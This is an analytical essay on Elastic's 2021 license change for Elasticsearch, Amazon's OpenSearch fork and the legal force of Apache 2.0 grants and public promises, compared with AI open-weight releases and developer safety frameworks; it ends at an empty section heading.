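# Elastic's 2021 license change and the Amazon fork: what they predict about open-weight releases and safety commitments in AI

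## Open-source licenses, forks, open weights and safety commitments

Elasticsearch is a search engine that many companies build into their own websites and computer systems. For its first decade anyone could use, change or sell it without paying, and in 2018 Elastic, the company that develops it, promised never to change the license on that code. In January 2021 Elastic dropped that promise and moved new versions to more restrictive terms, and Amazon started a rival version from the last copy published under the old terms. Some AI developers have publicly promised to release models that anyone can download, and some to hold a model back until its safeguards are adequate. Whether they are likely to drop their promises as Elastic did depends largely on the kind of promise.

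### Earning money from free software

Elasticsearch indexes large collections of data, such as an online shop's product pages or the activity logs of thousands of servers, so that they can be searched quickly. Its companion program, Kibana, displays the results as charts and dashboards. Shay Banon began writing Elasticsearch on nights and weekends in 2009, published the code in 2010 and co-founded Elastic in 2012. By January 2021, when Elastic announced its new license terms in the post *Doubling down on open, Part II*, the company employed hundreds of engineers.

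Elastic is a vendor, meaning a company whose main business is selling software or services built on a project it controls. Free software brings such a company customers because developers download the program at no cost, come to depend on it, and later work for employers who can pay. *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024), an overview of licensing trends by the law firm Goodwin, lists the usual ways to make money from free software: paid support, a closed version with premium features, and paid hosting. Elastic's *Doubling Down on Open* (2018) argued that a company living on support fees has little reason to make its product easier to use, and that a separate paid edition splits the community in two. Elastic preferred the open core model, in which the main program is free and the vendor keeps ownership of additional features, some of which it sells by subscription.

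Hosted services upset this arrangement. Suppose a retailer wants search on its website. It can download Elasticsearch, find machines to run it on, install it and keep it up to date, or it can pay a cloud company to do all that and send its data and queries over the internet. The cloud company uses the same free download, so it pays for machines and operations staff but not for most of the engineers who wrote the program. The retailer may also already buy the rest of its computing from that company. Amazon had sold hosted Elasticsearch since 2015, in competition with Elastic's own hosted product. *What's up with these new not-open source licenses?*, from GitHub's policy team, argues that once a cloud company has the first relationship with a customer, the software vendor finds it much harder to build one that leads to a sale.

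Elastic complained that some cloud providers took open-source products and gave nothing back, diverting money from development. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, replied in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* that it had submitted nine sets of changes to Elasticsearch and, in 2020, made more than 230 contributions to Lucene, the search library Elasticsearch is built on. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a cloud company can send back every fix it writes and still collect the fees that would have paid for Elastic's engineers.

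### The licenses, and who decides what counts as open source

Elastic could not forbid the practice and keep an open-source license. An open-source license is one approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, and it allows anyone to use, change and share the code for any purpose. The OSI tests each license against its ten criteria, listed in *The Open Source Definition* (2006). The sixth criterion forbids restrictions on any field of endeavor, so a license that excludes cloud companies fails. Under the OSI's procedure, described in *The License Review process* (2006), anyone may comment on a proposed license on a public mailing list, normally for 60 days, before the OSI's board votes.

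Software licenses of the kind at issue here fall into three groups:

- A permissive license allows almost any use, including building the code into a closed product, provided that people who pass it on keep the required notices.
- A copyleft license also allows any use, but anyone who distributes a modified version must put it under the same license.
- A source-available license lets people read the code but restricts some uses, usually selling it as a hosted service.

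Permissive and copyleft licenses can both be open source. The Open Source Initiative dislikes "permissive" as the opposite of copyleft because every open-source license gives permission, but the usage is common and there is no handier term.

| License | Group | May a cloud company sell the software as a hosted service? |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Permissive | Yes, and it need not publish its own code |
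| Affero General Public License, version 3 (AGPLv3) | Copyleft | Yes, but it must offer users the source code of any version it has modified |
| Server Side Public License (SSPL) | Source-available | Only if it publishes the source code of the whole system that runs the service |
| Elastic License 2.0 | Source-available | No |
| Business Source License | Source-available | Only if the vendor's additional terms allow it, until that version becomes open source |

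Elastic moved Elasticsearch and Kibana from Apache 2.0 to a choice between the SSPL and the Elastic License. Elastic says the current version of its own license has three limits: users may not provide the product to others as a managed service, get around the license keys that protect paid features, or remove legal notices.

The SSPL is harder to classify because, on paper, it allows hosting. The database company MongoDB wrote it in 2018 after concluding that the AGPLv3 left too much room for argument. Under the AGPLv3, a cloud company that hosts an unmodified program doesn't have to release any code. Under the SSPL, according to MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ*, anyone who offers the program as a service must release all the software behind that service, including the tools for management, monitoring, backup and storage. The OSI's reviewers concluded that nobody could currently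 comply with such a term. Goodwin reads it as a commercial measure that pushes most would-be hosts to buy a separate license from the vendor. MongoDB withdrew the SSPL from review once rejection looked certain. In *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, the OSI's board accepted that Elastic could choose whatever terms suited its business but objected to Elastic describing the result as open.

The database company MariaDB introduced the Business Source License. According to its *Adopting and Developing BSL Software*, non-production use is free from the start, and each version converts to an open-source license no more than four years after its release.

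### Relicensing and forking

Relicensing means publishing later versions of a project under different terms from earlier ones. Other vendors did this both before and after Elastic. VentureBeat's *Elastic CEO reflects on Amazon spat* mentions the databases MongoDB in 2018 and CockroachDB in 2019, and Goodwin adds HashiCorp in 2023 and Redis in 2024. A vendor's freedom to relicense depends partly on who owns the code, since outsiders write some of it. Many vendors therefore ask outside contributors to sign a contributor license agreement, which gives the project's owner broad rights over their code. Without one, Goodwin warns, the vendor may have to find each contributor and ask permission, rewrite their code, or leave it under its old terms. Leaving it under the old terms may cause little trouble if the license is permissive, but can block the change altogether if it is copyleft.

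Earlier versions keep their original license terms. MongoDB's releases from before October 16, 2018 remain under the AGPLv3. Anyone unhappy with new terms can therefore start a fork, a separately maintained project that begins from a copy of another project's code and competes with it, but they have to find the engineers. Amazon's fork, later named OpenSearch, began from Elasticsearch 7.10, the last version under Apache 2.0. HashiCorp's license change led to OpenTofu, a fork of its Terraform software backed by the Linux Foundation.

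### Model weights and safety frameworks

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what an AI model does. Many developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet. This resembles Amazon's hosted search, except that competitors can't download the weights and offer the same service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the license says about their use.

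Downloading a model gives people real independence from its developer. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. However, Meta released Muse Spark Open in October under its own license with what it calls "limited commercial terms", whereas two months earlier it had released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0. Even Glimmer falls short of open source as many in the field understand it. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, who called Glimmer's license truly open source but noted that Meta had withheld the training data and code.

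A company that releases one model's weights may also keep other models closed. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The supply of strong open models also depends heavily on China. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) estimated that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would outperform the best Western one.

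A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It typically names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and sets a threshold for each. It then commits the developer to strengthen safeguards, delay release or halt training when a model reaches a threshold. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds for release that Meta itself set in its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

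### Granted rights, release promises and conduct commitments

A license, a blog post about future licenses and a safety framework differ in what they give the public, though all three can sound like the same kind of commitment.

A granted right is a permission that a license has already given for a released version. Users of Elasticsearch 7.10 have one under the Apache License 2.0. In SPDX's standard copy of the *Apache License 2.0*, the copyright license is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", provided that users keep to its conditions. The patent license is a little weaker, since it ends for anyone who sues over patents in the software. Everyone who downloaded the AI model Muse Glimmer has the same right over its weights, which Hugging Face (2026), the main public library of models, made available under Apache 2.0 on August 10.

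A release promise is a statement that future versions will be released on the same open terms. Elastic's best-known promise comes from a 2018 page, quoted in AWS's reply, on which Elastic wrote that it had not changed the license of its Apache 2.0 code, "and we never will". Read strictly, those words cover only code that existed in 2018, from which Elastic could not have withdrawn the license anyway. AWS read them as covering later versions too, and accused Elastic of breaking its promise. In a post from the same year, Elastic gave a broader assurance, "We will remain an open source company."

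The closest recent parallel in AI is a narrower promise by Meta. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reported in August that Meta had promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. Meta kept that promise in October with Muse Spark Open, which is the same model, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. But the promise covered one model and came due within about two months, so it tells us little about how an open-ended promise would hold up under several years of commercial pressure, as Elastic's had to.

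A conduct commitment is a statement of how a developer will behave. AWS made one when it announced its fork, pledging to run the project jointly with a community of contributors. Safety frameworks consist largely of such commitments, and the first version of Anthropic's, in 2023, included one to pause training if safeguards fell behind. Unlike a release under an Apache license, a conduct commitment gives the public neither a copy of anything nor permission to use one. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the company is keeping it.

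Confusing the three leads to bad forecasts. Someone who mistook Elastic's release promise for a granted right would have expected version 7.11 to come out under Apache 2.0. Someone who made the reverse mistake would have expected customers to lose their software in January 2021, but AWS was offering 18 versions of Elasticsearch at the time and the change affected none of them. The same errors are possible with AI models. Meta can decline to release a successor to Muse Glimmer, but it cannot cancel the Apache license on the weights that people already have. Whether it can cancel the license on Muse Spark Open depends on the wording of that license, which Meta wrote itself, and readers can't tell from the label "open-weight".

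If an AI developer abandons a commitment about its own conduct, like a promise to pause, nobody can step in as Amazon did. Amazon had a complete working copy of Elasticsearch and a license to develop it, but there is no earlier version of a developer's behavior for anyone else to copy and maintain. Any pressure to keep the promise has to come from something other than a fork, such as the law, a contract, or customers and staff who are prepared to leave.

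Permanence also has a drawback for model weights that it rarely has for a search engine. An irrevocable license simply protects users of Elasticsearch. But an AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability after releasing a model's weights may want to withdraw them, and its safety framework may even require that, when other people already have copies. Meta acknowledges that open weights raise considerations of their own, and says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training for that reason. Under its framework, Meta can stop a model from being released. After a release, the firmer the right Meta has granted to use the model, the less it can do to honor a commitment to limit that use.

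## What Elastic and Amazon did between 2018 and 2024

Elastic's complaints about Amazon go back to October 2015, when Amazon began selling hosted search as Amazon Elasticsearch Service. This was more than two years before Elastic promised not to change its license. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, called the service "a great partnership between @elastic and #AWS" on Twitter (TechTarget, *AWS faces Elasticsearch lawsuit for trademark infringement*). Elastic says there was no partnership, and that for years customers believed it backed Amazon's product. The Elasticsearch name also mattered personally to Shay Banon, because he had taken out a loan in 2011 to register it as a trademark.

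### The 2018 promise

On February 27, 2018, Banon announced that Elastic would publish the source code of X-Pack, its set of additional features for tasks such as security, alerting and machine learning. Until then outsiders could not read that code, even for the features that Elastic gave away. From version 6.3, the public repository for each of Elastic's main products would hold the existing code under Apache 2.0 and a new X-Pack folder under the Elastic License, a source-available license. The standard download would include both, and people who wanted only the Apache code could download it separately.

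Keeping both kinds of code in one place gave users reason to wonder how long the Apache code would keep its license. Elastic responded in April 2018, on a page titled "We Opened X-Pack", that it had not changed the license on that code, "and we never will". The promise, as AWS quotes it, named Elasticsearch, Kibana, and two programs that collect data and feed it into Elasticsearch, Beats and Logstash.

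In February Elastic had referred only to "existing" Apache code, which lends some support to the narrow reading of the promise, that it covered only code already released. But AWS read the promise more broadly, and so did the WordPress news site WP Tavern, which reported in 2021, in *ElasticPress.io Service Considers Next Move after Elasticsearch Abandons Open Source Licensing*, that Elastic had gone back on it.

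### Open Distro and two lawsuits

AWS released Open Distro for Elasticsearch on March 11, 2019, according to OpenSearch's *Get Up and Running with Open Distro for Elasticsearch*. It combined Elastic's Apache-only build with extra features Amazon had written, all under Apache 2.0. Netflix and Expedia backed it.

Adrian Cockcroft, an AWS vice president, gave AWS's reasons in *Keeping Open Source Open*. He wrote that since June 2018 Elastic had mixed so much proprietary code into the project that customers could no longer tell what they were getting. He said that neither the release notes nor the documentation made clear which features were open source, and that developers could unknowingly breach the Elastic License by fixing a bug in the wrong part of the code. He also complained that most new users were running proprietary software, and Elastic's own figures support him. In January 2021 the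 company reported that over 90 percent of new downloads were of the standard package, and offered the number as evidence that users liked it.

Amazon also had a commercial interest. Open Distro's first release offered encryption, user authentication, alerting and support for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Elastic's X-Pack had many of the same features. Elastic had kept those features out of its Apache-licensed code partly so that Amazon could not host them, and Amazon was now giving away substitutes.

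The two companies had talked beforehand, and their accounts differ. Cockcroft wrote that AWS had offered significant resources for a community-run version of Elasticsearch without proprietary code, and that Elastic had made clear it would carry on as before. Banon replied in Elastic's *On "Open" Distros, Open Source, and Building a Company* that Amazon had demanded preferential treatment, and that Elastic had told it to submit its changes like everybody else. Both accounts could fairly describe the same offer, since a company that assigns many engineers to a project usually wants a say in how it is run.

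Banon called Open Distro a fork and observed that none of the earlier forks of Elastic's products had lasted. AWS denied that it was a fork. By the usual definition AWS was right, because Open Distro relied on Elastic for each new version of the core program. Elastic could therefore cut it off from new versions by ending the releases under the Apache license.

Elastic went to court twice in September 2019. On September 4 it sued floragunn, the German maker of a security add-on called Search Guard, for copying Elastic's proprietary code. Amazon had included Search Guard code in its products. In a post to Search Guard's users, Elastic named Open Distro and Amazon's hosted service among the products affected. It did not sue Amazon over them and said it had no reason to think Amazon had meant to use infringing code.

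On September 27 Elastic sued Amazon itself for trademark infringement, seeking damages and a permanent injunction. It argued that customers would think Elastic had sponsored or approved Amazon Elasticsearch Service and Open Distro. It also alleged false advertising, saying that Amazon's service disabled some features of Elasticsearch and included code that Elastic did not offer. The OpenAtom Foundation (2023), a Chinese open-source organization that translated the court papers, notes that Amazon pleaded fair use among its defenses. In trademark law that broadly means using a name to describe a product truthfully. Amazon's service did run Elasticsearch, though the tweet about a partnership would have been harder to defend.

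### Elastic's case for the change

Elastic announced its new terms on January 14, 2021, to take effect from version 7.11. People who built the programs from source code could choose between the SSPL and the Elastic License. Elastic's ready-made downloads would come under the Elastic License alone, according to a company statement that the Linux news site LWN quoted in *Banon* (2021).

Within a week Banon published an angrier explanation, *Amazon: NOT OK*. He wrote that Amazon had been selling Elastic's software under Elastic's trademark since 2015, after announcing a partnership that did not exist. He also accused Amazon of shipping code that Elastic believed a third party had copied from Elastic's commercial products, and of recently taking "inspiration" from the design of Elastic's proprietary features. Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Tencent had all found ways to collaborate with Elastic,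 so he did not accept that a cloud company had to behave this way. Elastic had already gone to court, but it could change the license by itself, and Banon thought the change would most likely not affect ordinary users.

Nobody disputes what Amazon called its service or what Vogels tweeted, although no court ruled that the name infringed Elastic's trademark. The charge of copying had substance. In a joint statement that Elastic published in September 2022, floragunn acknowledged that Search Guard had used Elastic's source code in violation of copyright. According to the same statement, Amazon had included some of the accused code before it learned of Elastic's allegations, and removed the code from all current versions after it learned of the lawsuit, which largely clears it of bad faith. Banon's post gives no examples to support the charge about feature designs.

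Whether Amazon hosted the software without collaborating depends partly on what counts as collaborating, since Amazon did send code back. It also did nothing that the license forbade. In a late 2021 interview for VentureBeat's *Elastic CEO reflects on Amazon spat, license switch*, Banon called Amazon's use of the Apache code "perfectly fine and legal". He said he objected to the name and the confusion it caused, and that changing the license was quicker than waiting for the lawsuit.

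That explanation is incomplete, because a new software license does not stop anyone from using a trademark. The license probably helped indirectly. Once Amazon could no longer host new versions of Elasticsearch, it would have to offer customers something else, and the name would describe that product less accurately.

Elastic had a good argument that most users would notice nothing, since more than nine in ten new downloads were already under the Elastic License and Elastic said its free features would remain free. But a count of downloads leaves out Amazon's hosting customers, who didn't need to download the program, and is weak evidence about the companies that had chosen the Apache terms on purpose. Elastic wrote in its *License Change Clarification* that the Elastic License, as it then stood, did not allow people to redistribute the products or run modified versions in production. So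 a business that shipped an altered copy of Elasticsearch inside its own software would have had to use the SSPL for new versions or reach an agreement with Elastic.

### Amazon's answer

AWS announced its fork on January 21. It argued that Elastic had chosen a license that let anyone host the software, had gained users quickly because of it, and now wanted to keep that benefit without the competition. AWS said it had been a good member of the project, sending its changes to Elastic first and then building on Elastic's releases. It accepted that Elastic had the right to change its license, but objected to the claim that Amazon had forced the change and to Elastic's description of the SSPL as "free and open". AWS said Elastic believed the new terms would lock competitors out of the hosting market and let it "build a bigger business".

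Elastic hardly denied that last charge, since it announced that the change would restrict cloud providers from offering its software as a service. The companies disagreed about whether Elastic was protecting its business or trying to capture the market, and no document can settle that.

Amazon's strongest point was that Elastic had broken its promise. Neither Elastic's announcement nor Banon's attack on Amazon mentions the promise. According to AWS, Elastic had added a footnote to the 2018 page that said "circumstances have changed". The footnote is a weak excuse, because several of the circumstances were not new. Amazon had launched its service, given it the disputed name and claimed a partnership in 2015, and Elastic knew all of this when it wrote "never". Open Distro and the lawsuits came later, but Amazon launched Open Distro in response to the way Elastic reorganized its code in 2018.

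Some outsiders doubted both companies' accounts. The journalist Christine Hall interviewed Simon Phipps, a former president of the Open Source Initiative, for *Is Elastic Stretching the Truth in Its Spat With AWS* (2021). Phipps argued that Amazon was a red herring because it was large enough to write or maintain its own search engine, whereas smaller regional cloud providers were not and would have to buy licenses. He described a "rights ratchet", in which a company uses open source to create a market and turns proprietary once it has enough customers. Hall added that Elastic's revenue had risen 43 percent in its most recent quarter, so competition from AWS was not ruining it. Phipps offered no direct evidence of what Elastic's managers intended, but his theory, unlike Banon's, explains why Elastic would change the license when it must have known that Amazon could afford a fork.

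### A new license and a new project

Elastic had promised in January to simplify the Elastic License, and it briefly considered going further by relicensing each version under Apache 2.0 after a fixed period, typically three or four years and never more than five. Banon said he worried that "you know who" would abuse the arrangement.

SPDX's *Elastic License 2.0* (2021) gives February 3, 2021 as the release date of Elastic License 2.0, which did not include that provision. The new license was still looser than the old one because it let people redistribute and modify the software. Its ban on hosting applies when a service gives its users "any substantial set of the features or functionality", so a company can still use Elasticsearch to power search in its own online shop. Elastic kept the SSPL as an alternative license for the source code, and said the change had been a "non-event" for most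 users.

Amazon published the first code for its fork, which it named OpenSearch, on April 12, according to The Stack's *Elastic forces Amazon to stop using "Elasticsearch" as the two settle dispute*. The code came from Elasticsearch and Kibana 7.10.2. AWS's *Introducing OpenSearch* says that removing Elastic's commercial features, code and branding took substantial work. Elastic's decision in 2018 to mix its commercial and open-source code must have made that work take longer. AWS warned that this early version was incomplete and unfit for production use.

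Unlike Elastic, AWS did not ask outside contributors to sign a contributor license agreement, which makes it harder for AWS to change the license later, as Elastic had just done. AWS also published permissive trademark rules so that other companies could use the OpenSearch name for their own services. Red Hat, SAP, Capital One and the monitoring company Logz.io publicly supported the project, though Amazon remained its main maintainer.

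OpenSearch released 1.0, its first version fit for production, on July 12, 2021, just under six months after Amazon announced the fork (OpenSearch, *1.0 is released!*, 2021). On September 8, AWS renamed its hosted product Amazon OpenSearch Service (AWS, 2021). Customers could still run Elasticsearch versions up to 7.10 on it.

### The compatibility checks

In mid-2021 Elastic also restricted what people could do with some programs that were still open source. Developers usually connect their software to a search engine with a client library, a ready-made component for a language such as Python or Java, and Elastic maintained the popular ones. From version 7.14, several of these libraries first checked the server and stopped with an error if it was not running a version of Elasticsearch that Elastic supported. Elastic's *7.14 Release notes* explain this for one of them. Beats and Logstash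 had begun to make a similar check in version 7.13.

Elastic (2021) defended the checks as a way to fail early, before an application misbehaved in less obvious ways. Philip Krauss, one of its engineering managers, said that OpenSearch was a different product and that the differences were already causing confusion. That argument became stronger as the two programs grew apart, but in August 2021 OpenSearch was designed to work with existing clients for version 7.10.2, and a warning message would have dealt with the confusion. OpenSearch (2021) also pointed out that the new clients would not connect to Elastic's own Apache-licensed builds of version 7, where there was no risk of confusion with Amazon's product.

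The checks caused trouble for developers who had no part in the dispute. WP Tavern's *Elastic Hits Back at OpenSearch, Making Client Libraries Incompatible* quotes Lars Holm Nielsen, who managed an open-source product called Invenio. He had expected his users to be able to run it with either search engine, but now he would probably have to choose one for all of them. Forty people gave the change to the Python library a thumbs-down before Elastic closed the discussion. But 10up, whose ElasticPress plugin had more than 6,000 users, said it barely used most of what Elasticsearch already offered and could probably go another couple of years without new features.

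Amazon responded with more forks. In *Keeping clients of OpenSearch and Elasticsearch compatible with open source*, it listed twelve client projects that it would fork from the last versions without the checks, and advised developers not to upgrade Elastic's libraries in the meantime. Elastic had shown that a company can make open code less useful to a competitor without changing the license, but Amazon could still fork the libraries because Elastic had left them under an open-source license.

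Of the four programs named in its 2018 promise, Elastic relicensed Elasticsearch and Kibana. In mid-2021 it said it was not changing the license on the Apache code in Beats and Logstash. In the same announcement, it moved two libraries closely tied to Kibana from Apache 2.0 to the new terms.

### The settlement

Elastic and Amazon settled the trademark case without a ruling. They filed a notice of settlement on November 30, 2021, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Elasticsearch, Inc. et al v. Amazon.com, Inc. et al* (2021), and Elastic announced the settlement on February 16, 2022. Elastic's chief executive, Ashutosh Kulkarni, told Digital Commerce 360 that AWS had agreed to stop using "Elasticsearch" in the names of its projects and services (*Elastic settles trademark lawsuit against Amazon's cloud unit*, 2022). The companies did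 not disclose the other terms.

By then Amazon had already renamed its main service, so the name remained mostly on web pages and in older project names. The Stack still found 3,841 results for "Elasticsearch" on Amazon's site when it reported the news. Elastic now had what Banon said he wanted, which was for the only Elasticsearch service on AWS to be Elastic's own. He credited the license change with speeding this up, and the order of events fits his account. Amazon kept the old name through more than a year of litigation, then announced its plan to rename the service three months after the license change. But the lawsuit was still running and may also have influenced the decision.

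### From 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, Elastic added the AGPLv3, an open-source license, as a third option for its source code (Willison, 2024) and declared that people could call Elasticsearch open source again. The practical change was limited because Elastic said there would be "no change" to its ready-made downloads (APMdigest, *Elastic Announces Open Source License for Elasticsearch and Kibana Source Code*). People who install the program in the usual way still get it under the Elastic License. The client libraries stayed under Apache 2.0.

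In 2026 Elasticsearch and OpenSearch are still separate products. Elastic promotes its commitment to open source on a page called *Open source, and here's why*, and it still offers Elasticsearch under source-available terms as well. OpenSearch has kept the Apache license and is now a Linux Foundation project. Amazon still sells it as a hosted service, and AWS's *Document history for Amazon OpenSearch Service* lists new features as late as September 2025.

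## What a license change can and cannot take back

Elastic could put new terms on version 7.11 of Elasticsearch, but the wording of Apache 2.0 kept it from changing the terms of 7.10.2, which people had already received under that license. Many AI developers now release model weights under Apache 2.0, so they face the same limit on what they can take back.

### What Apache 2.0 grants

Section 2 of the license, in the copy that SPDX publishes, is a copyright grant that lets anyone copy, change, distribute and sublicense the software. Sublicensing means granting the same permissions to others. Section 3 is a patent grant, under which a contributor who holds a patent on a method used in its code cannot demand payment from people who run that code. Both grants are perpetual, worldwide, free of charge and irrevocable. They come from "each Contributor", so Elasticsearch users received them from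 outside programmers as well as from Elastic.

A user who files a lawsuit claiming that the software infringes a patent loses the patent license that day but keeps the copyright license. The copyright license mainly requires people who distribute the software to include a copy of the license and keep the existing notices. "Irrevocable" means that Elastic cannot withdraw the copyright license from a user who meets these conditions, even if Elastic's business has changed.

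Neither section requires anyone to write another version. Section 4 also lets people who modify the software offer their changes, or the whole modified program, under "additional or different license terms" if they meet the original conditions. Elastic could do this too. As the lawyer Kyle Mitchell explains in *Two Kinds of "Relicensing"* (2023), the new terms then cover the difference between the old release and the new one.

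A vendor can also announce new terms for old releases, but Mitchell notes that this only gives users a second option. When many projects moved from version 2 of the GNU General Public License to version 3, people could still use the old releases under version 2. To take away the old permissions, the vendor would have to revoke the old license. Mitchell says the general rule is that whoever grants a license can revoke it at any time, which is why the word "irrevocable" matters.

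The MIT License, another common permissive license, does not mention revocation. Mitchell thinks its users are probably safe anyway. Open licenses nearly always take effect through contracts, and a party to a contract can't take back what it gave just because it wants to. The vendor would also find it almost impossible to track down every copy. But he wonders whether a large company might one day send a competitor a revocation notice just to delay it, and whether lawyers underestimate how much central download sites have changed that practical obstacle. The second doubt applies strongly to AI because so many people get model weights from Hugging Face. Removing a model from the site would not cancel anyone's license, but it would make copies harder for new users to find.

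### What the contributor agreement added

Outsiders had written part of Elasticsearch, so to change the license Elastic needed rights over their code as well as its own. Under section 5 of Apache 2.0, a contribution normally comes in on Apache terms, but a separate agreement between the contributor and the project takes precedence, and Elastic had one. In *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic*, DeVault (2021) called this agreement a "loophole" because the project's 1,573 contributors had kept their copyright but allowed Elastic to distribute their work without restriction. He hoped readers would learn never to sign such an agreement.

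Dirk Riehle, in *Two types of open source communities*, assumed that the change was legal because Elastic must either own all the code or hold agreements of this kind. A reader corrected him, noting that Elastic's agreement gave the company an irrevocable license rather than ownership. A contributor who objected to the change therefore could not withdraw code from version 7.11, just as Elastic could not take 7.10.2 away from its users.

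Some developers thought Elastic did not need the contributor agreement. IanKelling (2021), commenting on LWN's *Elastic promises "open"—delivers proprietary*, argued that anyone can combine Apache code with new code under a proprietary license, whether or not contributors have signed anything. Wol (2021), replying to a similar point under the same article, wrote that probably nobody can change the license on the Apache code itself, but that a closed product may include it. The two views are compatible, and section 4 of the Apache license supports both.

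The contributor agreement let Elastic license all of version 7.11 on its own terms, without having to meet the Apache conditions for outsiders' code. That made the change simpler, but following DeVault's advice would not have prevented it. For the same reason, OpenSearch's lack of a contributor agreement protects users less than it might seem to. AWS would have to respect the conditions on outsiders' code, but it could still release its own future work under a different license.

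If Elasticsearch had been under a copyleft license, the AGPLv3, with the same 1,573 copyright holders and no contributor agreement, the license would have bound Elastic like everyone else unless the company got every contributor's consent or rewrote their code. Jensen and Scacchi, in *License Update and Migration Processes in Open Source Software Projects*, give the Linux kernel as an example of how a growing number of contributors with differing goals and values can slow or prevent a license change.

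Copyleft does little to restrain a vendor that holds rights over all the code. MongoDB, for example, moved its database from the AGPLv3, a copyleft license, to the SSPL. A rival that forks the last open version must keep its own changes under copyleft, so the license binds everyone except the vendor. The best protection against relicensing is therefore a copyleft license on code whose copyright many people share, but few vendors would choose this because it limits their own options.

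### A company running version 7.10.2

Suppose a company uses Elasticsearch 7.10.2 for the search box in its online shop in March 2021. It first has to find out which build it has. When truth_is, a user of Elastic's forum, asked whether upgrading to 7.10 would keep their firm under Apache 2.0, they were told that only part of that version's source code carried that license. If the company took the standard download, as most people did, its rights come from the Elastic License, and it never had Apache rights to the whole package.

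If it chose the Apache build, its position looks like this:

| What the company might want to do | With 7.10.2 under Apache 2.0 | With 7.11 or later under Elastic License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Run search in its own shop | Yes | Yes |
| Change the program and ship it inside another product | Yes | Yes, if it leaves the legal notices and license keys alone |
| Sell hosted search with direct access to most features | Yes, but Apache 2.0 gives it no right to Elastic's trademarks | No |
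| Grant sublicenses | Yes | No |
| Use Elastic's new fixes and features | No | Yes |

The shop loses very little by upgrading. According to Elastic's license FAQ, a contractor may also set up the software for clients' internal use. A company that sells hosted search has to stay on 7.10.2 or find a replacement. Elastic License 2.0 also gives users less protection against revocation than Apache's license does, since its main grant, in SPDX's copy, includes neither "perpetual" nor "irrevocable".

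Staying on the old version caused no problems in March, but it did four months later. OSV's *CVE-2021-22145* (2021), a vulnerability database entry published on July 21, describes a flaw in how Elasticsearch reported errors. According to Elastic, anyone able to submit arbitrary queries could send a malformed one and get back an error message containing leftover data, possibly including stored documents or login details. The flaw affected every version from 7.10.0 to 7.13.3. There was no workaround, and Elastic said in its release notes that users had to upgrade to 7.13.4.

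Version 7.13.4 came under the new terms, and the company could accept them and get the fix for free. Apache 2.0 also allowed it to write its own fix, but if it copied Elastic's, it would be using code it had only under the new license. It could also switch to OpenSearch 1.0, which had come out nine days before the database entry, but it would then depend on Amazon's engineers to deal with flaws in the code inherited from 7.10.2. In March it could not have switched, because Amazon had not yet published any of the fork's code.

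Some users had no fix. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-22145 log* lists its Elasticsearch package, version 7.10.2, as affected and gives no repaired version. In August, Search Guard (2021) advertised long-term support for 7.10.2 and told customers they could run it "safely and securely". But it promised only critical fixes to its own security add-on, which would not repair Elasticsearch's error reporting.

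The company had the same legal rights over 7.10.2 in July as in March, but the program was now riskier to run. Software that stores private data needs continual repair, and permission to repair it is most useful to a company whose employees can do the work. Waiting might have been reasonable for an online shop that never exposes raw queries to outsiders, but not for a hosting company whose customers write their own queries.

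### Whether anyone could enforce "never"

Apache 2.0 did not require Elastic to release version 7.11 on open terms, so anyone hoping to force it to do so would have had to rely on the 2018 promise. Contract law is poorly suited to enforcing that promise, because American and English courts generally look for an exchange in which each side gives or promises something, and people who merely read Elastic's web page gave nothing in return.

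Contributors did give Elastic code, but they would have to show that the promise was part of the bargain. Mitchell thought there was no such bargain. He wrote in *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong* (January 2021) that Elastic had never promised contributors it would keep releasing new code under the Apache License forever, only that code already released under that license would remain available under it. He did not discuss the page on which Elastic wrote "never".

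American courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. Broadly, the person suing has to show that the other side should have expected people to act on the promise, that the person suing did act on it, and that only enforcement would avoid an injustice. English courts mostly allow the equivalent doctrine as a defense, not as a reason to sue. The best American claimant might be a company that picked Elasticsearch over a rival in 2019 because of the promise and built a hosted product on the software.

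That company would still have had a difficult case. Elastic could have argued that the promise covered only existing code, that it was unreasonable to rely on a marketing page when the license itself contains no commitment about future versions, and that the company still had 7.10.2. Even if the company had won, it might have received only the cost of switching to other software. A court would be reluctant to order Elastic to publish years of future work under Apache 2.0.

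AWS, the business with the most obvious grievance, conceded Elastic's right to change the license. So the episode did not settle whether a statement on a public web page, addressed to nobody in particular, can bind a company to each reader who relies on it, or how much weight a court would give a word like "never" in an ambiguous sentence.

Riehle treated this as a moral question. At first he saw nothing to complain about, because he knew of no promise. When a reader quoted the 2018 page to him, he conceded that it made Elastic look worse, but asked whether the company had lied or had believed what it wrote. The difference also matters legally, since a lie may count as deception where an honest change of mind does not.

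Riehle had earlier proposed that vendors publish a pledge clarifying their intentions. He reported that the idea had gained little support, and guessed that vendors prefer not to make statements about the future. A vendor that wanted its promise to be enforceable in court could instead write it into its contracts with customers or contributors, who do give something in exchange. AI developers' safety frameworks have the same weakness as Elastic's page, because a member of the public who reads one gives nothing in exchange and would struggle to prove a loss if the developer changed it.

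### The same test applied to model licenses

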